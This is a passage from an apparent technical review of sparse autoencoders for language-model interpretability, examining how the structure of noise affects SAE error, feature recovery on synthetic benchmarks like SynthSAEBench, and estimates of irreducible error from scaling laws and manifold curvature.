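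SAE reconstructions of real activations did have plateaus, so removing the SAE error does not destroy them. Adding a more realistic ε to the synthetic activations would probably not create them either. The synthetic activations seem to lack plateaus because of how their latents are combined, which means a generator with realistic noise can still produce an unrealistic signal.

Error correction is one proposed explanation for plateaus. A model that computes with overlapping features needs to suppress the interference between them, and the same mechanism would suppress small amounts of noise. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's report objected that such results would be expected even without superposition. Measuring the effect with KL divergence can also create the appearance of a plateau. Giglemiani and colleagues saw a step-like KL curve even when they changed activations just before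 the model's final linear map, where no layers remain to correct anything, so they relied on distances between activations.

### Newer models and newer autoencoders

Nobody appears to have published Gurnee's comparison for Gemma Scope or later SAEs. The 2.2 to 4.5 range and the near-match at layer 6 come from GPT-2 small. Later studies do support the underlying ideas that models tolerate small changes and that the direction of a change matters.

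Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, studied GPT-2 Large by moving gradually between the activations of two prompts that differ only in their last word. Some but not all pairs of prompts showed clear plateaus, which became sharper with every layer the change passed through. Holding the MLP outputs constant eliminated the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The effect of the same noise can therefore depend on how many layers follow it.

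The broadest evidence comes from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They found plateaus in six newer models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and asked whether a change along one direction has more effect than an equally long mixture of two. They modelled the response as a function of

Σ uᵢ|fᵢ·v|ᵖ

where v is the change, the fᵢ are candidate feature directions and the uᵢ are their sensitivities. At p = 2 a mixture is as effective as its parts, after allowing for their sensitivities. A higher p means that concentrating the change on one feature has more effect.

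In Gemma 2 9B, directions built from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", had an average p of 2.42. The directions of the most active latents in a Gemma Scope SAE averaged 2.28. Random directions, principal directions, and averaged differences between randomly paired activations all had values near 2.

These values suggest that the covariance of the noise determines most of its effect, but not all. At p = 2.28, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only 4% longer than a single direction to have the same effect. If the formula held for an even mixture of 34 directions, about the number of features active at once in SynthSAEBench, the mixture would have to be 24% longer. So noise concentrated on a few features can do somewhat more damage than noise that has the same covariance but is spread over many.

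Anyone who repeats Gurnee's test on a newer model will need to choose the baseline carefully. In some of the models Delisle and Tan studied, Gaussian noise with the activations' covariance would lie almost entirely along the dominant direction, where SAEs make very little error. The difference between two ordinary tokens' activations would not have this problem. The two baselines gave similar results in GPT-2 small, but they could therefore give very different results in other models.

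Comparisons between recent SAEs also show that the size of the error is a poor guide to its effect. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a normalised squared error of 0.13 and a KL score of 109 for a TopK SAE. A design called RouteSAE had a larger error, 0.17, but changed the predictions less, with a KL score of 83. ScopeSAE itself had an error of 0.24 and a KL score of 495, more than four times RouteSAE's KL per unit of error. The paper attributes this high KL to a shift of probability towards the correct next token, so a high KL does not always mean that predictions got worse. Gurnee's result is not ambiguous in this way, because the loss rose too.

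### Consequences for synthetic noise

White noise with the same total variance or FVU as real SAE error would still be unrealistic, because it would affect a language model too little. In GPT-2 small, it would cause at most half the KL divergence that real SAE error causes.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) addresses the same problem in its random control for changes to a model's activations. It adjusts the length of the random direction until the model's output changes as much as it does under the real intervention. Doing this with synthetic data would mean making white noise 1.5 to 2.1 times as long, which would multiply its energy by 2.2 to 4.5, so its FVU would no longer match. Changing the noise's covariance instead avoids that trade-off.

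Most synthetic benchmarks can't measure such effects because their activations aren't fed into a model. One remedy is to attach a small network. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested their method on a two-layer network that removes Gaussian noise from inputs with known features. They found that p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions and fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from the features. Experimenters could use such a network to compare how much damage different kinds of noise do, while knowing exactly which features are present.

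Coloured Gaussian noise can do as much damage as SAE error, but it fails the error norm test. Jittering all feature directions equally produces noise that passes that test, but this noise is white on any given activation, so it should do no more damage than Gurnee's random points. Coloured noise whose variance grows with the number of active features could both pass the test and do as much damage as SAE error.

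## How does the kind of noise change measured feature recovery?

An SAE can gain more from using latents on noise when the same amount of noise is concentrated in a few directions. Average recovery scores may still change very little, because most features barely overlap with those directions. Nobody appears to have tested this on data with planted features, so the evidence comes from calculations and from experiments with related kinds of noise.

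### Equal noise in 768 directions or in 8

Suppose noise in 768 dimensions, as in SynthSAEBench, has a total variance of 76.8, slightly less than a tenth of the signal energy. White noise would have a variance of 0.1 in every direction, and noise confined to 8 directions would have 9.6 in each.

A feature that has a weight of 4.5 when active and fires on 1% of activations has a variance of 4.5² × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.2. An SAE that learns this feature can lower its average squared error by at most that much. A latent on one of the 8 noisy directions can lower the error by 4.8, which is 24 times as much. This is only half of the 9.6 because latents can't be negative, so removing the other half takes a second latent pointing the opposite way. With white noise, a latent in any one direction would lower the error by only 0.05, so using the latent for the feature would lower it more.

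The limit on active latents discourages coding noise. When the feature is active, its latent reduces the squared error by 4.5², or about 20, while a noise latent that fires half the time reduces it by 9.6 per firing on average. A TopK SAE would therefore tend to use a noise latent only when the noise along its direction is large. The last column of the table gives the average number of noisy directions per activation in which the noise exceeds 4.5 and would outrank the feature.

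| Directions containing noise | Noise variance in each | Error one latent could remove | Directions with noise above 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 64 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 76.8 | 38.4 | 0.6 |

With noise in 8 directions, 16 latents that fire only above this level would take up 1.2 active places per activation and remove 42 of the 76.8 units of noise. Sixteen features that each fire 1% of the time would account for only 3.2 units. With noise in 64 directions, the noise would almost never outrank an active feature. How much the noise competes with features therefore depends on its power, its concentration and the SAE's L0.

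The noise barely changes the readings of most features, however concentrated it is. The noise variance along a feature direction y is yᵀΣy, which averages trace(Σ)/d over random directions, or 0.1 in both cases. Among 16,384 random features, even the one closest to the 8 noisy directions would have a noise variance of only about 0.4.

A feature that lies entirely within the noisy directions is much harder to detect, because the noise along it has a variance of 9.6. Without interference from other features, the best threshold on a reading along the feature's direction would give an F1 of about 0.18, compared with close to 1 under white noise.

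The latents lost to noise would also have little effect on the average. Sixteen latents are 0.4% of a 4,096-latent SAE. If noise lowered each one's cosine similarity with its matched feature from 0.8 to 0.15, the MCC would fall by 0.0025. In a toy SAE with 100 latents, losing 16 in the same way would lower the score by about 0.10, so small experiments could exaggerate the harm.

Concentrated noise also correlates the errors of different latents. For two latents that read the activation along random directions, the typical correlation between their noise is 0.04 with white noise and 0.35 with noise in 8 directions. False firings would therefore tend to occur on the same tokens. MCC and F1 would not show this because they evaluate each latent separately, but it could mislead someone who looks for related concepts by finding latents that fire together.

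In principle, concentrated noise is easier to handle. A random feature has about 99% of its squared length outside the 8 noisy directions, so an encoder that ignored those directions would lose almost none of the signal and avoid all the noise. But the SAE can also reduce its squared error by reproducing the noise.

Korznikov and colleagues found evidence in real activations that latents can lower reconstruction error just by pointing in high-variance directions. They trained SAEs whose dictionary directions stayed fixed at random values, so the dictionaries learned no features. In Gemma 2 2B, directions drawn uniformly explained 43% of the variance, and directions drawn to match the activations' covariance explained 57%. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were 27% and 43%.

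### Superposition noise in SynthSAEBench

SynthSAEBench has structured interference but no added noise. Its features have base firing probabilities from 0.4 down to 0.0005, and average weights fall from 5 for the most common features to 4 for the rarest. About two thirds of the features belong to a hierarchy of 128 trees with four children per parent. Siblings never fire together, and a child's weight grows with its parent's.

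A reading along the direction of feature i gives

yᵢ·x = wᵢ + Σ wⱼ(yⱼ·yᵢ)

where the sum over all the other features is the superposition noise, leaving out the constant b. Unlike white noise, it depends on the signal. Weights are never negative, so a given feature always pushes the reading in the same direction. Parents and children push at the same time. The interference is also uneven across directions, because common features cause more of it. The most common feature contributes a variance of about 6 along its own direction, while the average direction has a total variance of about 1.

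Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on this data, giving each 4,096 latents and 200 million training samples. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 and ran each setting with five random seeds. Matryoshka SAEs, in which nested subsets of the latents must each reconstruct the activation, had the best F1 (about 0.88) and MCC, despite poor explained variance. Raising L0 improved recall and lowered precision.

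The supervised probes faced the same interference and still averaged an F1 of 0.974, so superposition noise leaves enough information to detect the common features almost perfectly. But the probes learned from the true labels, so the gap between them and the sparse autoencoders doesn't show how well an unsupervised method could do.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the interference by changing the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. They kept the number of features the same and trained every SAE at an L0 of 25. If activations keep their usual length, the interference along a random direction has a standard deviation of about 1.8 in 256 dimensions and 0.7 in 1,536.

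More interference lowered explained variance for every type of SAE except matching-pursuit SAEs, whose explained variance rose while their MCC and F1 fell. These SAEs choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best matches the part of the input still unexplained.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If 4,096 latents point in random directions in 256 dimensions, the best match for an arbitrary leftover vector removes about 5% of its squared length. In 1,536 dimensions it removes less than 1%. After 25 steps, the latents would explain about 70% of pure noise in 256 dimensions and 20% in 1,536, without matching any true feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this overfitting, but the SAE isn't memorising the training data, since it can fit the leftovers of a new activation just as well.

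The direction score can also rise while the detection score falls. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the standard deviation of every feature's weight from 0.5 to 10, MCC improved and F1 fell for every SAE type. They suggest that strong firings made the directions easier to find, while weak firings became hard to distinguish from interference. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well but activate different latents. An SAE can therefore find the right directions without detecting the right firings, so a study of noise needs to report both scores.

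### Rare features disappear first

In the test by Korznikov and colleagues described earlier, all 3,200 features were equally common. In a more realistic version, also without noise, firing probabilities ranged from about 1 in 300,000 to 6%. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the features the SAEs found were among the most common.

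The firing probabilities explain much of this. Korznikov and colleagues spread them evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of the variance and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore miss the rarest features, more than half of the total, and lose only about 1% of the variance. Fitting a small amount of noise could reduce the error more than recovering all of these rare features.

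Interference is also stronger in this test than in SynthSAEBench. Its standard deviation along a random direction is about half the size of a typical feature, compared with less than a quarter there. The low recovery therefore reflects a particularly difficult test, in which features are both rare and crowded into the available dimensions.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench. They scored recovery by the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest latents. At an L0 of 20, TopK scored 0.64, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. At an L0 of 100, BatchTopK scored 0.49 and Matryoshka 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka SAEs did better than BatchTopK on the same benchmark, using a different score and different training settings. If the choice of score and training settings can reverse a ranking on noise-free data, a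 comparison between kinds of noise has to keep both fixed.

### Experiments and theory with white noise

Older dictionary-learning experiments vary the amount of white noise. *Learning Dictionary From Signals under Global Sparsity Constraint* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) planted 50 directions in 20 dimensions and tested 11 noise levels, with standard deviations from 0 to 0.1. A direction counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with a learned one was above 0.99. The paper's own method recovered more than 85% of the directions at every noise level.

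For that result, the researchers gave their method the true total number of non-zero weights and gave two of the competing methods the true noise level. Neither would be known for an SAE on a language model. They also tested uneven noise, but only on photographs, which have no true dictionary, so they measured image quality instead of feature recovery. Some of that noise grew gradually from one corner of the picture to the other, so it varied mainly between samples rather than between directions within a sample.

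*Multi-Dictionary Learning for Low Rank Sparse Coding* (2025) tests methods at signal-to-noise ratios from 30 down to 2 decibels and compares each method's fit to the noisy data with its fit to the clean signal. With many non-zero weights, a competing method called CMOD fitted the noisy data better than the clean signal, which suggests that it was using weights to represent noise. This comparison would be easy to add to SAE benchmarks, and it would detect latents wasted on noise even when the noise is white.

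In *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (2016), an autoencoder recovered nearly all of a planted dictionary from clean data and about as much from data with weak noise.

In theory, too, a little white noise does little harm. *Sparse and spurious* guarantees a solution that gets arbitrarily close to the true dictionary as the noise variance shrinks to zero. With noise present, the number of samples needed appears to grow as 1/r², where r is the error allowed in the dictionary, so halving the error would take four times as many samples. *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* (2013) extends its guarantee only to very small, bounded white noise.

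Some theorists allow more noise but restrict its direction. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013) say in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* that their algorithm tolerates substantial noise if the noise is incoherent with the dictionary, which roughly means that it doesn't line up with any dictionary direction. Gaussian noise meets this condition. This matches the 768-dimension example, in which noise most harms the recovery of features that overlap with the noisy directions.

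*Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method* (2014) treats noise as small additions to the feature weights instead of as a separate term. This works if the features span the whole space, because any noise vector is then a combination of features. In the 768-dimension example with 16,384 features, the additions would typically be 0.015 per feature, whether the noise is white or concentrated. The data are then noiseless but only approximately sparse.

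### What happens when the covariance changes

The closest experiments on noise covariance test simpler methods that look for one or a few directions. *Covariance Eigenvector Sparsity for Compression and Denoising* (2012) explains why coloured noise can change the directions that principal component analysis finds. White noise adds the same variance in every direction, so the directions in which the signal varies most stay the same, whereas coloured noise adds more variance in some directions than in others.

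*Missing-Data-Induced Phase Transitions in Spectral Partial Least Squares* (2026) tests partial least squares, a method that finds directions along which two datasets vary together. The test data contain one planted shared component, plus noise whose correlation between coordinates j and k is r raised to the power |j − k|. Every coordinate keeps a variance of 1, so the total noise power stays fixed as r rises from 0 to 0.95.

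Recovery of the planted component fell sharply as r increased. At r = 0.9, the noisiest direction has about 350 times the variance of the quietest, and the recovery curve differed from the white-noise prediction by 0.55 on average. Changing the noise covariance can therefore sharply reduce recovery even when total noise power is fixed. The result may not carry over to SAEs, which have thousands of latents and can use a few to fit noise and still recover features with the rest.

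### Whitening the activations first

If uneven variance draws latents towards noise, whitening the data before training might help, because it evens out the variance. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) tested this on Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*. In their two-dimensional simulation without noise, whitening made the sparsest dictionaries match the true one. On the language models, it lowered explained variance by about 5% but improved several interpretability scores.

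The best-supported gain is in sparse probing, which tests whether a single latent can identify a concept. Accuracy rose from about 0.76 to 0.81 for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. Sarawatula and Klindt also report that ReLU SAEs gained 54% on SCR and 372% on TPP, two tests that remove latents and measure the effect on classifiers. They found no significant change on either test for TopK SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* advises against using SCR and TPP, partly because some SAEs' scores got worse as training progressed.

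Whether whitening reduces noise's share of the total variance depends on which directions contain the noise. Suppose that the signal has variance 1 in each of 768 directions and that noise adds variance 9.6 in each of 8 of them. Noise makes up 9.1% of the total variance before whitening and 0.9% afterwards, because whitening shrinks the directions that contain it. Suppose instead that the signal has variance 2 in each of half the directions and none in the rest, and that white noise adds variance 0.1 in every direction. Noise again makes up 9.1% of the total before whitening, but 52% afterwards, because whitening enlarges the directions that contain only noise.

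Sarawatula and Klindt recognise this risk and say their SAEs may use capacity on noisy directions. However, they describe converting the reconstruction back to the original scale before measuring its error, so high-variance directions would still count for more in the loss. Whitening would then change the encoder's input and the sparsity penalty, but not the reward for reproducing concentrated noise.

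*From Sparse Signals to Sparse Residuals for Robust Sensing* (2010) describes a more targeted method, standard in signal processing when the noise covariance Σ is known, of multiplying both the data and the dictionary by Σ^(−1/2). This evens out the noise instead of the total variance, and gives the loss that suits coloured Gaussian noise. Nobody knows Σ for a language model, but an experimenter using synthetic data does, and could use this method to measure how much of the harm comes from using the wrong loss.

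### The missing experiment

A direct test would keep SynthSAEBench's features and weights and change only the noise. The noise's total variance would stay at 76.8 while the number of noisy directions fell from 768 to 256, 64 and 8. For each of the three smaller numbers, the noise could lie in random directions, in directions spanned by common features, or in directions spanned by rare ones. Adding white noise in all 768 directions and a noise-free control makes 11 conditions. Testing three SAE types with five seeds each in every condition would require 165 SAEs. At the 15 to 20 minutes per SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report, the experiment would take about 41 to 55 hours on one H100 GPU.

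The calculation above predicts that average scores may hardly change, so the experimenter should also plot each feature's recovery against the noise variance along its direction and count the latents that lie mostly within the noisy directions. Training supervised probes on every dataset would show whether noise had destroyed the information about a feature or the SAE had failed to use it. Because noise can occupy active latents, each comparison should cover several values of L0.

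A further condition could use signal-dependent noise with the same average covariance as the white noise. Any difference in recovery between the two would then come from how the noise relates to the features, not from how its variance is spread across directions.

### Faulty training or unsuitable data?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso blame poor recovery on SAE architectures and training, because the linear model holds exactly in their benchmark. Others think real activations don't fit that model. If they are right, even a perfectly trained SAE would fail to find clean features.

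The strongest evidence that training causes poor recovery comes from Choi and colleagues, who also used noise-free data. TopK SAEs recovered 3,072 equally common features with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, but with 12,288 features the average fell to 0.18. The researchers' own method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each activation. It recovered nearly all the features in all 16 settings, so the data contained the necessary information.

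A better encoder alone doesn't make up for a bad dictionary. When Choi and colleagues kept the dictionary of a ReLU SAE and recalculated the weights, the correlation with the true weights rose from 0.83 to 0.98 for 3,072 features, but only from 0.16 to 0.17 for 12,288 features.

ConSDL's success seems to conflict with the failure of matching-pursuit SAEs, which also have a more powerful encoder. Dictionary size may explain the difference. Choi and colleagues studied recovery of complete dictionaries, whereas SynthSAEBench's recommended SAEs have one latent for every four features. The features without latents leave a residual that a powerful encoder can fit with the wrong latents. It is unclear whether ConSDL would avoid this problem.

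Some of the poor recovery on SynthSAEBench may come from the training objective, which better optimisation wouldn't fix. Dorrell shows that an ideal sparse dictionary can't contain a parent feature and its child as separate latents unless they point in the same direction. The dictionary does better with latents that never fire together, such as one for labradors and one for all other dogs. Most of SynthSAEBench's features belong to parent-child hierarchies, while Choi and colleagues' features fire independently. An activation can therefore be an exact sparse sum of features and still violate the assumptions under which sparsity identifies them.

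The evidence from real models is mixed. TopK's large advantage in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test did not carry over to Gemma 2 2B, where TopK SAEs with partly random components remained competitive with fully trained ones. They conclude that the advantage was an artefact of the simplified data. However, their scores on Gemma don't measure feature recovery, because the true features are unknown.

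Better training makes results on real models more consistent. Compared with the average of six SAE types, ConSDL improved agreement between dictionaries from separate runs by 18%, and agreement between their weights by 36%. In Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests, agreement between dictionaries correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true features, but those tests contained no structured noise. Noise concentrated in the same few directions could attract latents to them in every run, so the runs would agree on latents that match no feature.

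Adding concentrated noise to Choi and colleagues' data would help distinguish between the explanations. If ConSDL still recovered the features and ordinary SAEs did not, the problem would be how SAEs learn. If ConSDL also failed while supervised probes still detected the features, the sparse linear model would more likely be the problem.

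## How does the kind of noise change estimates of irreducible error?

White noise can look like error that no dictionary could remove, however wide, while the same amount of noise in only a few directions may not affect the estimate. Curved features can produce similar error without any noise. An estimate of irreducible error is therefore weak evidence about how much noise the activations contain.

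### The scaling law and its floor

The standard estimate comes from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs at OpenAI on activations from GPT-2 small and from GPT-4 and smaller models of the same design. They then fitted the loss as a function of the number of latents n and the number of active latents k:

L(n,k) = A(k)n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

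Here L is the FVU. The first term is error that a wider dictionary removes, at a speed set by the exponent α(k). The second term, B(k), is the floor, the error that the formula predicts for unlimited width. For GPT-4 the fit gave

A(k) = e^(−0.50) k^0.26, α(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k, B(k) = e^(−1.32) k^(−0.085)

These coefficients imply the following values.

| L0 | Exponent α | Floor B | Loss at 131,072 latents | Loss at 16.8 million latents |
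|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

With 16.8 million latents and an L0 of 32, irreducible error makes up two thirds of the loss. Doubling L0 lowers this error by only 6%. The scaling law holds only for small L0, because reconstruction becomes trivial once there are about as many active latents as dimensions.

Gao and colleagues had not expected the loss to have a floor, because an SAE with unlimited latents could have one pointing exactly at every possible activation and so reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active latent. They added the floor term, B(k), because the curves fit much better with it. The floor therefore describes the loss over the widths they trained and is not a proven limit. They tentatively suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured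 may be pure Gaussian noise.

### How slowly an SAE learns noise

To see how noise would behave, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with 32 active latents on 768-dimensional Gaussian data. The loss fell as a power of dictionary width, with an exponent of −0.04, compared with about −0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small, also 768-dimensional. Making the dictionary 64 times wider would cut the loss by 15% on the Gaussian data and by 66% on the GPT-2 activations.

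A rough calculation gives a similar exponent for the noise. A latent helps to reconstruct a random vector only if it points in a similar direction, which is rare in 768 dimensions. If the dictionary consists of random directions and each vector is reconstructed from its 32 best-matching latents with the best possible weights, about 69% of the noise remains with 16,384 latents and 56% with 1,048,576, which is an average exponent of 0.05.

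A theorem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) supports the same conclusion for a simpler dictionary, whose directions are all perpendicular. If the number of active latents stays fixed as the number of dimensions grows, the share of white noise they capture shrinks towards zero.

Shi and colleagues describe the Gaussian experiment as support for an unstructured component in the activations. The support is indirect, because the experiment shows only how the noise part of the loss would scale if noise were present. The experiment also let the SAE use all 32 active latents on noise. In a real activation, features also compete for those latents, so the noise part of the loss would probably fall even more slowly.

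### Mistaking a slow decline for a floor

Suppose that at 16,384 latents, missing features contribute 0.19 to the FVU and noise contributes 0.12. As the dictionary widens, these contributions fall as power laws with exponents of 0.26 and 0.04, respectively. Both tend to zero, so none of the error is irreducible, yet the scaling law with a floor of 0.077 fits the total almost perfectly.

| Latents | Missing features | Noise | True total | Fitted curve |
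|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.190 | 0.120 | 0.310 | 0.310 |
| 131,072 | 0.111 | 0.110 | 0.221 | 0.221 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.064 | 0.102 | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| 1.07 billion | 0.011 | 0.077 | 0.088 | 0.095 |

Across seven widths, doubling from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents, the fitted curve stays within 0.0002 of the true total. The true total would drop below the supposed floor only once the SAE had about 9 billion latents. The floor is also a poor measure of the noise, which still contributes 0.10 at a million latents.

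### Noise that is not white

Noise that varies in fewer directions is easier to learn. If Gaussian noise varies in only 32 directions, 64 latents in opposing pairs can reconstruct it exactly, with one latent of each pair active. The noise then adds nothing to the irreducible error, but it uses 32 active latents that could have represented features. A fit at fixed L0 might therefore show extra error on the features.

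The random-dictionary calculation can also be repeated for an intermediate case, noise in 256 directions. With 32 active latents, about 40% of the noise remains at 16,384 latents and 27% at 1,048,576, so the remainder falls as a power of the number of latents, with an exponent of about 0.10. Noise with the same total energy therefore leaves less error when it is concentrated in fewer directions, and that error looks less like a floor.

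How easily an SAE can learn signal-dependent noise depends on the noise's structure. If each feature's direction jitters at random, the noise on any single activation is white, so it is as hard to learn as ordinary white noise. The amount of noise varies from token to token, but the average loss doesn't show this. By contrast, a component that appears whenever two particular features are active together is easy to learn, because the SAE can give that combination its own latent. As the SAE gets wider, such components would disappear from its error, starting with the most common combinations, as missing features do.

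### Splitting the error into three parts

A total loss curve can't separate noise from the SAE's own mistakes. Engels and colleagues tried to separate them with a model that divides SAE error into missing features, a dense part of the activation, and error that the SAE introduces. They combined the curves of total FVU and nonlinear FVU for SAEs of different widths with similar L0. The nonlinear FVU stayed flat at the middle layers they studied.

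This decomposition takes the nonlinear FVU as the introduced error. The dense part is the level that the total FVU approaches at unlimited width, minus the nonlinear FVU. The remaining error at a given width is attributed to missing features. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the total FVU approaches 0.186 and the nonlinear FVU is 0.122, so the dense part is 0.064.

| Latents | Missing features | Dense part | Introduced error | Total FVU |
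|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.311 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.251 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.219 |

The estimate of the dense part depends heavily on extrapolation. If the total approached 0.15 instead of 0.186, the dense part would shrink from 0.064 to 0.028, and the difference of 0.036 would count as error from missing features.

The split between dense and introduced error is exact only if the missing features and the dense part lie in directions that the learned features don't use, and if no linear map can predict any of the introduced error. Otherwise, as Engels and colleagues recognise, the nonlinear FVU is only an upper limit on the introduced error. Suppose white noise makes up 18.6% of the variance, the signal varies equally in all directions, and the SAE recovers the signal perfectly. Their method would then report an introduced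 error of 0.151 and a dense part of 0.035, although the SAE introduced no error.

### What a test with white noise can validate

In the simulation described earlier, the estimated dense part correlated 0.98 with Gaussian noise in the input, and the estimated introduced error correlated 0.90 with noise in the output. The method can therefore separate these two sources when the noise is white and the features resemble SAE latents.

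But correlations this high are possible even when the estimates are far from the true values. Suppose the noise had the same covariance as the signal. The share of the noise that a linear map could predict would then equal the noise's share of the total variance. If noise made up 10% of the variance, the map could predict only 10% of the noise, so the method would count 1% of the variance as dense and 9% as introduced. At 20%, the figures would be 4% and 16%. The dense estimate would be far too low, but its correlation with the true amount would still be 0.97 across evenly spaced noise levels starting at zero.

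Input noise was probably not counted as introduced error in the simulation, because its correlation with the estimated introduced error was only 0.14. But the simulation used white noise, much of which can fall in directions where the signal hardly varies. Noise concentrated in the directions where the signal varies most would be more likely to be counted as introduced error, and Engels and colleagues did not test it.

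The output noise is an even less demanding test, because no regression could predict it, whereas part of the real introduced error can be linear. The simulation also reused the SAE that had produced the artificial activations, so the dictionary already contained every true feature. The simulation therefore could not test what happens when an SAE learns slightly wrong directions.

The method failed on sums of random vectors even without noise, probably because missing features create nonlinear error when they overlap at random with learned ones. Its accuracy therefore depends on how the true features are arranged, which nobody knows for a language model. The flat nonlinear FVU at the middle layers looks more like the result from the simulation built from SAE latents, which is some evidence that real features don't overlap at random.

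### Curvature without noise

An error floor can also appear when activations contain no noise but lie on a curved surface, or manifold. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways to move along it. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though it takes a plane to contain it. Curvature is how quickly the surface bends away from a flat approximation. A few latents span a flat space, so they can only approximate a small patch of a curved surface.

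Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested this idea on noiseless data from 150 synthetic manifolds in 128 dimensions. They started with flat spaces of intrinsic dimension between 4 and 16, and bent all but 13 of them by adding a sum of 256 cosine waves in random directions. They varied the bending independently of the intrinsic dimension. For each manifold, they trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents and between 256 and 4,096 latents in total.

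The SAEs reconstructed the flat manifolds almost perfectly, with a relative error below 0.00002. Among the 113 curved manifolds with an intrinsic dimension of at least 7, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how quickly error fell with width, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error left at 4,096 latents, and intrinsic dimension explained 23%. These figures exclude curved manifolds of lower intrinsic dimension, where 32 active latents are enough to span both the flat approximation and the directions in which the surface bends.

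The experiment shows that curvature can leave a substantial error without noise, but it doesn't show that the error is irreducible. Zaher and colleagues argue in an appendix that the error would persist even with infinitely many latents, because any fixed number of active latents spans a flat space. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' observation that one latent is enough to reconstruct an activation if it points exactly at it. The conclusion of Zaher and colleagues' paper is more cautious than the appendix, and leaves open whether the error would persist with infinitely many latents.

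When n latents cover a manifold of intrinsic dimension d, the distance from a point to the nearest latent shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), so the squared error falls as n^(−2/d). At the Gemma layers where Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor, d is approximately 15 to 26, which puts 2/d between 0.13 and 0.08. A 64-fold wider dictionary would then remove 42% of the error at d = 15 and 27% at d = 26. White noise is the extreme case, as Zaher and colleagues point out, because it is flat but has as many intrinsic dimensions as the space around it.

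### Geometry in Gemma 2

Zaher and colleagues also measured the loss of 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they estimated an exponent for how quickly loss fell with width and compared it with the geometry of the activations. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together predicted the exponents for whole blocks of layers left out of the fit, with an R² of 0.83 for the 2B model and 0.96 for the 9B model. Formulas based only on a layer's depth did much worse, with best R² values of −0.29 and 0.18, respectively.

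These exponents come from fits without a floor. At three layers of the 2B model, such fits gave exponents from 0.12 to 0.23, but fits with a floor gave 0.38 to 0.40. Curvature may therefore predict the exponent from fits without a floor mainly because layers with high curvature have high floors.

An error floor could be fitted at only six layers, three in each of two models. Within each model, the floor was higher at layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension. With so few layers, a perfect ordering in both models would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Curvature and intrinsic dimension also rank the layers in the same order, so the result can't show which one matters.

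Noise would also affect the curvature measure, which is the share of variation that a flat fit misses among 200 neighbouring activations, minus the share it misses among 30. The number of directions in the flat fit is the estimated intrinsic dimension. White noise in thousands of dimensions has no curvature, but with 20 directions the measure would give it a value of about 0.28. Those directions capture about 83% of the variation among 30 neighbours, because there are so few points, and only about 55% among 200. A layer with more noise could therefore look more curved and have a higher floor, so the Gemma results don't separate the geometric explanation from the noise explanation. The synthetic experiment avoids this problem because Zaher and colleagues set the curvature themselves.

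### Latents that crowd onto common features

Curved features can also keep an SAE from learning other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath study this in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They treat training as a choice of how many latents nᵢ to give each feature, so as to minimise

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, Lᵢ is the loss on that feature and N is the total number of latents. If each feature needs one latent and the frequencies fall as i^(−(1+α)), the SAE learns the N most common features and the loss falls as N^(−α).

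An SAE can use many latents on one manifold, each covering a small patch. Suppose the loss on each manifold falls as n^(−β), where n is the number of latents on it. If β is smaller than α, latents accumulate on the most common manifolds, total loss falls only as N^(−β), where N is the total number of latents, and the number of features found grows more slowly than N. In one simulation with a single manifold and many ordinary features, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

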